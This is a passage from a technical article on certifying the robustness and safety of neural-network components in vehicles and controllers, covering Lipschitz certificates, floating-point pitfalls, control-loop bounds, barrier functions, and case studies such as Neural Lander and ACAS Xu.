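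An error of 1% is acceptable for comparing networks, but it is 10,000 times larger than a failure probability of one in a million. The assumption that the values are normally distributed is also least certain in the tail, because a few thousand values can show that the middle of the distribution looks normal but contain almost no information about events that occur once in a million runs.

### From one input to a rate of failure in use

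Levy and colleagues point out that aviation guidelines such as ARP 4754, which covers aircraft system development, call for quantified failure probabilities. A probability for noise around one input doesn't meet that need. The engineer has to average over the inputs the system will encounter, weighting each kind by its share of use. Suppose a vehicle's network has the following proved limits.

| Condition | Share of use | Failure probability per frame, at most | Contribution |
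|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| City traffic | 9.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fog | 0.1% | 10⁻² | 10 × 10⁻⁶ |

The total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per frame, and fog accounts for 84% of it, although just a thousandth of the driving is in fog. Further work on clear roads would hardly change the total. If each limit holds with 99.9% confidence, all three hold together with at least 99.7% confidence.

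A small failure probability per frame can still mean a high failure rate per hour. At 30 frames a second, a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per frame allows an average of 1.3 wrong frames an hour. This average is the same even if failures come in clusters.

The engineer could also estimate the overall failure rate directly, by testing on inputs drawn from the same distribution as in use. If n such tests produce no failure, the failure probability is below about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure, for any network. Smoothness can reduce the number of tests needed, as it did for the median, but only if the engineer has a useful bound on L.

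### When the assumed distribution is wrong

All these proofs and estimates depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. Small errors in that distribution matter because rare failures lie in its tail. In the toy network, if σ is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the failure probability rises from Φ(−5) to Φ(−4), a factor of 110. A sensor that reads 0.2 too low has the same effect. If a loose connector makes x₁ read zero once in 100,000 readings, the failure probability is at least 10⁻⁵, about 35 times the original value, even though the noise is normal the rest of the time.

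Correlated errors are just as dangerous. The concentration bound stays the same however many inputs there are only because it assumes their noise is independent. Suppose 100 sensors share a power supply and all drift by the same amount. Their combined error has a standard deviation of 10σ, so a bound of Φ(−5) on the failure probability rises to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. If the engineer knows how the errors are correlated, the formulas can account for the correlation.

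The weights can be wrong too. If fog makes up 1% of driving instead of 0.1%, the total in the vehicle example rises almost ninefold, even though the network is unchanged. A higher confidence level does not protect against such mistakes, because it accounts only for random variation in samples drawn from the assumed distribution.

Mangal, Nori and Orso suggest that engineers who do not know the real distribution can still learn something useful by using a standard one. That is reasonable for comparing two networks, but the result is weak evidence of how often either will fail on the road. To support a failure limit of one in a million, engineers would need millions of recorded sensor errors, or a physical reason why larger errors cannot occur.

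### Why rarity does not stop an attacker

An attacker chooses the input, so it does not matter how rarely it would occur by chance. For example, an image with 3,072 inputs might have a score of 1 that falls at slope 1 in a single direction. Noise with σ = 0.2 has a typical length of 11 but causes failure less than once in 3 million tries, because almost none of it points in that direction. An attacker who knows the direction can cause failure with a change of length 1. Szegedy and colleagues found the same pattern with handwritten digits.

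Webb and colleagues acknowledge that failing inputs may be too improbable for their search to detect, or may even have probability zero, and that the distance to the nearest failure may then matter more than how common failures are. If an attacker can tamper with the input, the engineer therefore needs a certified radius at least as large as the largest change the attacker could make.

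## Checking that the certificate holds on the deployed machine

An attacker may be able to exploit errors in the program that applies a theorem, even when the theorem is correct. The theorems behind a certified radius concern real numbers, but a computer stores a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. The common format float32 keeps about seven significant digits. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray distinguishes rounding in the certifier, which computes the radius, from rounding in the network, whose outputs then differ from those of the function in the proof. Programming mistakes and later changes to the network can also invalidate a certificate.

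### Power iteration stopped early

Because the power method approaches a spectral norm from below, a program that stops it early understates L and overstates the radius.

Suppose the first layer of a network has a diagonal matrix M with entries 4 and 1, and the safety score is ReLU(4·x₁) − 2. At x₁ = 1 the score is 2. The Lipschitz constant is 4, so the certified radius is 0.5, and the score does reach zero at x₁ = 0.5. Now suppose the power method starts at (0.01, 1), almost perpendicular to the direction M stretches most.

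| Rounds | Norm, power method | Claimed radius | Norm, Gram iteration | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.12 | 0.485 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.71 | 4.004 | 0.4995 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 0.534 | 4.00001 | 0.499999 |

After one round, the claimed radius is more than three times the true distance to failure. After three rounds, the norm is 3.999 and the radius is 0.5001, which is still slightly too large.

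Gram iteration, in the last two columns, approaches the norm from above. It replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, then does the same to the result, and so on. Each round squares the spectral norm. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so after n rounds

‖M‖ ≤ (Frobenius norm of the nth matrix)^(1/2ⁿ).

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the others. An engineer can stop at any round and still have a sound bound. Each round multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, so the method takes a lot of computation during training, but it only has to run once on a finished network. Simple closed formulas avoid the iteration but are too loose to replace it. On Murray's networks, they overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product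 over all layers by a factor of 10,000 to 10 billion.

The same caution applies to some networks that are 1-Lipschitz by design. Brau and colleagues describe layers that divide their weights by a power-method estimate, and others that cut off an infinite series after a few terms. Both kinds of layer can end up with norms slightly above 1.

### A certifier with verified code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found three faults in the code that Leino and colleagues released with GloRo, the training method that adds a "not certified" class.

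The first was in the power method, where the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector before dividing by it, to avoid dividing by zero. This is harmless for vectors of ordinary length, but in a layer with very small weights the added number can exceed the length, and the estimated norm is then too low. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which left the network's behaviour and its true constant essentially unchanged. The code then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and certified at radius 1.58, compared with 63% for Leino and colleagues' own robustly trained network. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

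The second fault was that the code certified the prediction at any radius when all the scores were tied, although such an input lies exactly on the boundary between classes. The third was a rounding error that made the computed Lipschitz constant 0 for weights near 10⁻³⁸.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a mathematical specification. The specification covers any list of scores that the certifier accepts at radius r. Every input that produces those scores must keep its class under any change of ℓ2 length up to r. They proved this in steps:

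1. The square-root routine never returns less than the true root.
2. Gram iteration never returns less than the true norm, even after the program shortens its numbers to 16 decimal places. The program bounds the error from each shortening and adds it back.
3. The norms give a valid Lipschitz constant for the difference between each pair of scores.
4. The final comparison accepts only if the winning score leads every other by more than that constant times r.

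The proof takes a few textbook facts about norms as axioms. The program computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding error, and it handles only dense ReLU networks without biases.

At radius 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified code. Attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be robust. Certifying one list of scores took about 8 milliseconds. Computing the norms beforehand took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, because arithmetic with exact fractions is slow.

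### Keeping the certifier's own rounding safe

Interval arithmetic can make a certifier sound with less computation, provided that the program rounds outward, with lower limits rounded down and upper limits rounded up. The earlier classifier, with a margin of 1.5 and L = 3, has an exact radius of 1.5/(3·√2) = 0.35355… A program that keeps three decimals and rounds to the nearest value reports 0.354, which is too large. With outward rounding, the program bounds √2 between 1.414 and 1.415, uses the upper limit in the denominator, rounds the result down and reports 0.353.

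*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* bounds local Lipschitz constants using interval arithmetic with as many digits as needed. Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that represents an approximate result as a set containing the true value, where a smaller set carries more information. The method computes such sets for the generalized gradient over a region, then uses them to bound the largest gradient norm. The paper proves that the bounds are sound, and that they can reach any chosen accuracy for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks whose kinks don't line up in special ways. Jordan and Dimakis's exact method is also sound in theory, but their program uses ordinary floating-point numbers and can return inaccurate values. The domain-theoretic method does not scale to large networks, so it is mainly useful for producing reliable answers on small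 ones, which engineers can use to test faster programs.

Murray made Gram iteration both fast and sound by multiplying the matrices in float64, which keeps about 16 digits, and adding a proven limit on the rounding error. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms then takes 19.5 seconds instead of 19 hours, and the results agree with the exact-fraction bounds to about ten digits.

### Rounding in the network

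Even a correct proof about a network in real arithmetic may not hold for the floating-point version that the machine runs. In real arithmetic, (x + 10⁸) − 10⁸ equals x and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. In float32, the numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so the same expression returns 0 for every x from 0 to 4 and jumps to 8 just above 4, which rules out any finite Lipschitz constant. The result also depends on the order of operations, since (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0 but 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1.

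Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can break published guarantees. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on integer programming, and darkened test images until the verifier only just accepted them as robust. They then searched the allowed region around each one for an image that the running network misclassified. They tried 32 digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images on five implementations of the same convolution, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 of 64 for one graphics-card implementation to 32 of 64 for another, which used a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors.

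An exact verifier has no margin for rounding error. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still construct a network for which CROWN gave a wrong result. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also constructed networks whose actual robustness differed from what an exact verifier computed. A particular trigger in the input switched on hidden behaviour in these networks.

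Murray tested whether the slack in a Lipschitz certificate is enough, using the networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified. In principle it is not, because all three networks had false certificates in float32, at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search starting from the certified test images found no false certificates at the radii people actually use. Murray then added a large constant inside each network and cancelled it in the last layer, as in the expression with 10⁸. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 test images at radius 0.3, but 24 of those certificates were false. For the CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

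Accidental rounding errors therefore look like a minor risk for ordinary float32 networks at ordinary radii. Rounding errors are a much greater risk when the weights come from someone the engineer doesn't trust. Murray also describes attacks from 2025 that are triggered by features of the computing environment, such as its precision or order of summation. A verifier that assumes one environment can't rule out different behaviour in another.

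### Subtracting an allowance for rounding

Jia and Rinard warn against fixing the problem by claiming a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.09999 instead of 0.1, because nothing guarantees that the reduction is large enough. Murray's check subtracts a proven allowance instead. Let m be the computed difference between the winning score and a rival, and L the Lipschitz constant of that difference in real arithmetic. The prediction is certified at radius r if, for every rival,

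m − L·r − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in m at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every other input in the ball. With m = 0.50, L = 1.4 and r = 0.3, Lr is 0.42, so the certificate holds only if the two errors add up to less than 0.08.

The program computes the error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by little more than the layer's norm, then adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. The table shows certified robust accuracy.

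| Network | Radius | Real arithmetic | float32, worst-case allowance | float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, the program also runs the network in float64 and measures the actual difference at each test input, so it can use a smaller allowance. CIFAR-10 loses the most because its images are long vectors and its radius is small. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while the part of the margin that protects against input changes grows with the radius. A network of the same design for handwritten characters, with a length-to-radius ratio one-sixth as large, lost about one percentage point.

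The method certified nothing in float16, which keeps about three significant digits. It also does not yet cover activations that introduce rounding error, such as tanh, or the specialised arithmetic of many AI chips. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

### Changes after the proof

Quantisation rounds weights, and often activations, to a coarse grid so that a network runs faster on small hardware, but this changes the function the network computes. For example, a 45-degree rotation has entries of ±0.707 and a norm of 1. On a very coarse grid with steps of 0.25, the entries become ±0.75 and the norm becomes 1.06. Twenty such layers have a norm product of 3.2, so a certificate calculated with the original product of 1 could overstate the radius more than threefold. The engineer has to compute the norms from the quantised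 weights.

Quantised activations need a separate allowance. Rounding 128 activations to the nearest 0.01 can move them by up to √128 × 0.005 ≈ 0.057 in ℓ2. Later layers can multiply this error by at most their Lipschitz constant. The engineer subtracts the resulting effect on the score difference twice, as with E₁ and E₂.

Quantising before the proof can remove the rounding problem. Jia and Rinard suggest grids coarse enough that every exact result is a multiple of some step more than twice the largest possible rounding error. Rounding each computed result to the nearest multiple then recovers the exact value, regardless of the order in which the terms are summed.

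A compiler may merge two layers, reorder a sum or choose a faster convolution. These changes preserve the function in real arithmetic but alter the rounding, so the error bounds must match the compiled program.

The engineer also has to convert a radius stated in preprocessed units back to sensor units. For example, the certified radius of Murray's particle-physics network is 0.1 standard deviations of each measurement. When a camera stores a 32 × 32 colour image as 8-bit values, rounding can move the image by up to √3,072/510 ≈ 0.109 in ℓ2. Two nearly identical scenes can therefore produce stored images 0.217 apart, so rounding alone can exceed the CIFAR-10 radius of 0.141. A smooth preprocessing step can count as the network's first layer, but a step that jumps, such as rounding, needs a separate limit on its error.

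### What a reviewer can check

A reviewer can find many of these faults without repeating the whole proof.

1. Recompute the norms with Gram iteration and a bound on its rounding error, using the weight file that the deployed machine loads. If the certificate uses LipSDP instead, check its matrix inequality with outward rounding, because the solver stops within a tolerance.
2. Halve the weights of one layer and double those of the next in a ReLU network without biases, several times over. The certified radii should barely change. This test would have exposed the first fault in the GloRo code.
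3. Attack the deployed program inside the certified radius, and include inputs with tied or nearly tied scores. Compute the distance of any successful attack exactly, since an image just outside the ball refutes nothing.
4. Run the deployed network and the verified one on the same recorded inputs, from the raw sensor data onwards. A difference in scores larger than the allowance means that the proof describes another program.

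A successful attack disproves a certificate, but failing to find one does not confirm it. On CIFAR-10, Murray's certifier for real arithmetic accepted 46.1% of the test images and attacks succeeded on another 33.4%, which left 20.5% undecided.

The comparison in step 4 covers only the inputs tried, so the reviewer should also test the arithmetic, and repeat both tests after any change of library, compiler or hardware. Murray tested the arithmetic of TensorFlow, a widely used machine learning library, by running single multiplications and additions. In float32, TensorFlow replaced the smallest nonzero results with zero, which the error model did not allow. Murray therefore ran the networks with other software and worked out larger error terms for machines that do this.

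## From a robust component to a safe system

Even a certificate that holds on the deployed machine covers only one run of the network. A controller runs many times a second, and each output changes the state of the vehicle or process, which supplies the next input. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, call properties of a single run "static" and point out that the tools for checking them generally cannot settle questions about the feedback loop, where effects can build up over time.

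### How an error travels around the loop

Let *x* be the state of a system, such as a temperature's distance from its target, and let the network choose the control *u* = *π*(*x*). Suppose the next state changes by at most *a* per unit change in the present state and by at most *b* per unit change in the control. Let *Lπ* be the network's Lipschitz constant.

Compare two runs from the same starting state. In one, the controller receives the exact state. In the other, it receives a measurement that is wrong by up to e at every step. If the two states are a distance d apart at some step:

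1. The controller's inputs differ by at most d + e.
2. Its outputs differ by at most Lπ·(d + e).
3. The next states differ by at most a·d + b·Lπ·(d + e).

Collecting the terms gives

next deviation ≤ (a + b·Lπ)·d + b·Lπ·e.

If a + b·Lπ is below 1, the deviation never exceeds b·Lπ·e / (1 − a − b·Lπ). The table uses a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and e = 0.05.

| Lπ | Factor per step | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps | Limit |
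|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.033 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 17.5 | None |

The error can stay bounded even when the calculated bound on it diverges. Suppose the next state is 0.8x + 0.1u. The controllers u = 3x and u = −3x both have Lπ = 3. The first controller multiplies every deviation by 1.1 at each step, so the error can grow past 17. The second halves every deviation, so the error never exceeds 0.015/0.5 = 0.03, which is less than the table guarantees for Lπ = 1. The Lipschitz constant measures how strongly the controller reacts, but not whether it pushes the state back or further away. A diverging bound is also valid at each step, so a limit of 0.24 may be good enough for a manoeuvre of ten steps.

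Some systems need a controller that reacts strongly, and making that controller smoother can make the system less safe. An inverted pendulum falls over without control, so a is above 1 and the bound diverges for every controller. If the next state is 1.2x + 0.1u, any two runs drift apart whenever Lπ is below 2, while u = −5x, which has Lπ = 5, shrinks every deviation by 30% per step.

A converging bound proves only that the real run stays close to the run with exact measurements. The engineer still has to prove that the run with exact measurements stays more than 0.05 away from any unsafe state. Other disturbances need their own terms in the bound. With Lπ = 1, a gust that moves the state by up to 0.01 per step can add as much as 0.1 to the deviation, twice the effect of the measurement error.

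Changing the measure of distance can sometimes turn a diverging bound into a converging one. *ContractionPPO* (2026), a method for training walking robots, trains one network to represent such a measure and another to act as the controller. It then uses the Lipschitz constants of both networks to bound how fast neighbouring runs approach each other.

### Lyapunov functions and barriers

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the goal state and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. If V falls at every step from every state where V ≤ c, except the goal, then a system that starts in this set of states never leaves it and approaches the goal.

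Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, check this condition on a grid, using the covering argument. Suppose every state is within τ of a grid point. Let L_V be the Lipschitz constant of V, and let L_f limit how fast the next state changes with the present state and the control. Between a grid point and a nearby state, the present value of V changes by at most L_V·τ, and the next value by at most L_V·L_f·(1 + Lπ)·τ. It is therefore enough that V falls at each grid point by more than

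L_V·( L_f·(1 + Lπ) + 1 )·τ.

This check can succeed where the error recursion fails, because it uses the actual control at each grid point, including its direction, and needs the Lipschitz constant only between grid points. For the earlier controller u = −3x, with V = |x| and a grid with τ = 0.001, the required fall using a and b separately is (0.8 + 0.3 + 1)·0.001 = 0.0021. At a grid point, V falls by at least 0.5·|x| − 0.015, allowing for measurement error. The check therefore succeeds wherever |x| exceeds 0.0342, which proves that the state keeps moving towards the goal until it is about 0.035 away, compared with a true limit of 0.03.

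Berkenkamp and colleagues allow part of the dynamics to be unknown and learn it with a statistical model that gives a confidence interval for the next state. V must decrease even for the worst state in that interval. Because the interval is statistical, the guarantee holds with a stated probability. Their method starts with a controller that already works near the goal and extends the proven region as it collects data. In a simulation, it improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

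A barrier function h proves that a system stays safe, whether or not it reaches a goal. The function is negative at every unsafe state. If h ≥ 0 at one step always implies h ≥ 0 at the next, a system that starts with h ≥ 0 never becomes unsafe. *Safety-Aware Learning-Based Control of Systems with Uncertainty Dependent Constraints (extended version)* (2022) proves a single grid theorem that covers both kinds of function. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reduces the number of tests by dividing the states into groups, each with its own sample spacing.

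The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) objects that such checks assume the worst possible change between tested points, and that a check after training does little to guide it. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) addresses the second objection by training on whole sets of states instead of single points. Once training converges, the barrier function is valid without a separate check. Its experiments used tiny networks, with at most ten neurons per layer.

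Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use Lipschitz-bounded networks for both the controller and the control Lyapunov function V. The known Lipschitz constants let them bound the second and third derivatives of V, so they can check larger cells. The table shows how long a graphics card took to verify that V decreases, using the smallest version of V.

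| System | State variables | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 seconds |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 seconds |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 minutes |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

For the pendulum, the proven region covered 72% of the state range, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller. Halving the Lipschitz limit on V reduced the time for the robot arm to 5.1 hours. But Wei and colleagues warn that shrinking V makes a fixed numerical tolerance larger relative to V, so part of such a speed-up comes from a less precise check. Their program can also report success when the condition might fail by up to that tolerance, so the required fall in V must exceed the tolerance.

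Wei and colleagues treat errors in the model of the system as a disturbance, and say that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the proven limit on those errors. This limit matters a great deal in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, where Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a heating and cooling controller keeps eight zones in a simulated building between 20 and 26 °C. LipSDP, the semidefinite method described earlier, gave the controller a Lipschitz bound of 8.3, compared with 19.8 from the norm product. They calculated that temperatures between recorded states could differ from the recorded ones by at most 0.997 °C, and reported a "certified" margin of 2.003 °C.

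This result is not a proof. Ziadi and colleagues estimated the building's Lipschitz constants from the steepest changes in recorded data, and such estimates can be too low. They also measured how well the data cover the possible states by the largest distance from any recorded state to its nearest neighbour. If all the records came from mild days, that distance would be tiny even though no record would be close to a heatwave. Finally, their theorem requires every recorded next temperature to lie between 20.997 and 25.003 °C, but in support they report only that temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, a wider range.

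### A drone that lands using a learned force

A quadrotor close to the ground gets extra lift from its own airflow, which makes precise landing difficult. In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict this force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor speeds. A conventional controller then subtracts the predicted force from the thrust it would otherwise request.

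This creates a loop inside the controller, because the predicted force depends on the motor speeds, and the motor speeds depend on the predicted force. The controller therefore uses the previous motor speeds to predict the force, then calculates new ones. With the drone's state held fixed, repeating this calculation converges if

L_a · ‖B⁻¹‖ < 1,

where L_a is the network's Lipschitz constant and B is the matrix that converts squared motor speeds into thrust and turning forces. As in the error recursion, the factor for one trip around the loop has to be below 1. Shi and colleagues enforce a limit on L_a by spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm and rescales it so that the norm product equals a chosen value.

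They then use a Lyapunov function to prove that the drone's distance from its planned path shrinks exponentially until it is at most

ε / ( λ·(k − L_a·ρ) ).

Here ε is the largest error in the predicted force, λ and k are the controller's gains for errors in position and velocity, and ρ limits how much the motor commands change between steps. For example, the limit is about 6 cm when ε = 0.5 newtons, λ = 2, k = 5 and L_a·ρ = 1.

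The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The planned path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
- The motor commands change between steps by at most ρ times the tracking error, which combines the errors in position and velocity.
- The error in the predicted force never exceeds ε anywhere in the operating range.

An engineer can guarantee the first condition by choosing the path. Shi and colleagues justify the second by arguing that the motors respond much faster than the position controller, but it cannot hold exactly, because a drone that is perfectly on track may still have to change its motor speeds to follow a curve. The third is the hardest to establish, because flight data show the error only at the states the drone visited. A small Lipschitz constant limits how fast the prediction changes between those states, but the engineer also needs a limit on how fast the real force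 changes.

Shi and colleagues trained Neural Lander's network on less than six minutes of manual flight with a 1.47 kg drone. In landing tests, the conventional controller without the network stopped 13 cm above the ground, while Neural Lander reached the ground and reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. On a path that passed low over the edge of a table, Neural Lander cut the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. Without spectral normalisation, the network could produce unexpected commands that crashed the drone. This is evidence that smoothness matters in practice, but the successful flights do not prove that the theorem's assumptions hold.

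### Control policies with a Lipschitz limit

In reinforcement learning, a network learns a control policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. The best policy can involve abrupt changes in action. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained an ordinary network to swing up a pendulum, and it learned to switch sharply between full torque in one direction and the other. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, it could no longer hold the pendulum upright. A policy with a Lipschitz limit of 4 handled the same delay, and its reward without disturbances was almost as good, at −157 compared with −153 for the ordinary network. A limit of 3 was strict enough to harm performance.

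They also trained policies to play the video game Pong from images. Scores range from −21, a total defeat, to 21, a perfect score. The last column gives the average size of the smallest ℓ2 attack found that made the policy lose.

| Policy | Lipschitz limit | Steepest slope found | Score | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | – |
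| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| Cayley layers | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | More than 200 |

Sandwich layers build a condition like LipSDP's into the weights. Individual matrices can then have norms above 1 as long as the layer as a whole does not amplify any change in its input. Spectral normalisation limits each matrix separately, and with a limit of 20 it produced a network that was far smoother than required and never learned to win. The policy with Sandwich layers has a similar maximum slope but plays well, so the choice of layer matters as well as the slope.

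Unlike the attack sizes, the Lipschitz limit is proven, but it restricts only how far the policy's output can move at each step and does not guarantee that the policy wins.

*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) applies a global Lipschitz limit to policies that learn by imitating recorded behaviour. According to *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026), earlier work on humanoid robots used such constraints mainly to reduce shaking, and usually applied the same limit in every direction. Many of these methods only penalise steep gradients during training, which gives no sound bound. If a controller keeps learning after deployment, the bound must be recomputed as the weights change. *Compositional Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) proposes a fast layer-by-layer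 formula for this purpose.

### Collisions that network properties missed

Reluplex proved properties of the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, such as that it never advises "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. Each property concerns one piece of advice at one moment. Even if these properties hold, the system may advise a turn too late or reverse it a few seconds later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft actually avoid each other. They made the assumptions favourable to the system: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately. Their method has two main ideas. The first is to round the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so that the network has only finitely many possible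 inputs and a program can simply run it on each. The second is to work backwards from collisions:

1. Divide all the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 sets.
2. For each set, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the advice being followed.
3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and keep only the states where they really give that advice.
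4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

If tracing every set backward eventually leaves no earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If a path instead reaches the edge of the range, it describes an encounter that ends in a near-collision. Bak and Tran replay that encounter with the original networks, without rounding, and use a finer grid if the original system avoids the near-collision.

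The search usually found a near-collision in the original system in less than a minute. In one encounter, the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but its own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. Another encounter is more worrying, because the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger.

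In a third encounter, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision. A Lipschitz certificate for the network would not reveal the problem, since a small ball around 180° does not contain −180°. Giving the network the sine and cosine of the angle instead would remove the jump. The system also switches between its 45 networks during an encounter, and a certificate for one network does not cover these switches.

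Random simulation found far fewer of these cases. On average, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained about 17 near-collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, no near-collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 882 feet per second.

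Bak and Tran also proved the rounded system safe when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It applies only to a system that actually rounds its inputs, and it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so a complete proof must also cover the time between checks.

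### What else a safety argument needs

A safety argument has to connect the network's certificate to the harm the system could cause. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls for evidence about the intended operating environment, the data, disturbed and unexpected inputs, and the integration of the network into the aircraft. It does not specify how much evidence is enough. In the process industry, according to Fink and colleagues, the functional safety standard IEC 61511 does not yet consider neural networks in safety systems.

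The argument requires evidence that inputs stay in the operating range. A controller's actions can take the system to states that were not in the controller's training data. A barrier function can rule this out for variables that the controller influences, such as speed, but not for the weather. A monitor can check each measurement against its limits while the system runs. It also has to check combinations, because a speed of 30 m/s and a fully turned steering wheel may each be within limits but should never occur together.

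The perturbation set must also cover the disturbances that occur in practice, and many are not small in any norm. The table gives ℓ2 sizes for a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change to the image | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|
| Every value changes by one brightness level | 1.5 |
| A sharp black-to-white edge, as tall as the image, moves by one pixel | 26 |
| A reflection turns a dark patch of 20 × 20 pixels white | 35 |
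| Fog brightens every value by 0.1 | 39 |

The best 1-Lipschitz networks certify fewer than a quarter of ImageNet photographs at radius 1, so none of these changes fits inside a typical certified ball. For blur, fog and camera movement, an engineer can instead describe the change with a few parameters and verify the network over their range. Sensor faults need a different defence. If a distance sensor freezes while a vehicle approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s, the error passes the 1.55 m limit from the earlier example in less than a tenth of a second. No reasonable perturbation set covers such a fault, so the system has to detect it, for instance by comparing the reading with one from a different type of sensor.

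Finally, a fallback has to act when the system refuses a certificate, and it has to act in time. Suppose a vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after three refused camera frames in a row, which takes 0.1 seconds. At 20 m/s it travels 2 m before braking and 33.3 m while stopping. The fallback therefore works only if the vehicle is at least 35.3 m from a stationary obstacle when the refusals begin. For a speed v, the function

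h = distance − 0.1·v − v²/12

is a simple barrier function for this requirement. As long as the vehicle keeps h ≥ 0, it can always stop in time.

Even rare refusals can be dangerous. If the system refused one frame in 10,000 at 30 frames a second, and the vehicle braked for each refusal, it would make about 11 emergency stops an hour and endanger the traffic behind. Braking only after three refusals in a row would prevent most of these stops if refusals were independent, but in fog they are likely to occur in clusters. Fog may also blind the sensors that the fallback uses. Engineers therefore have to test the fallback in the conditions that cause refusals, and give it sensors that do not fail for the same reason as the network's.
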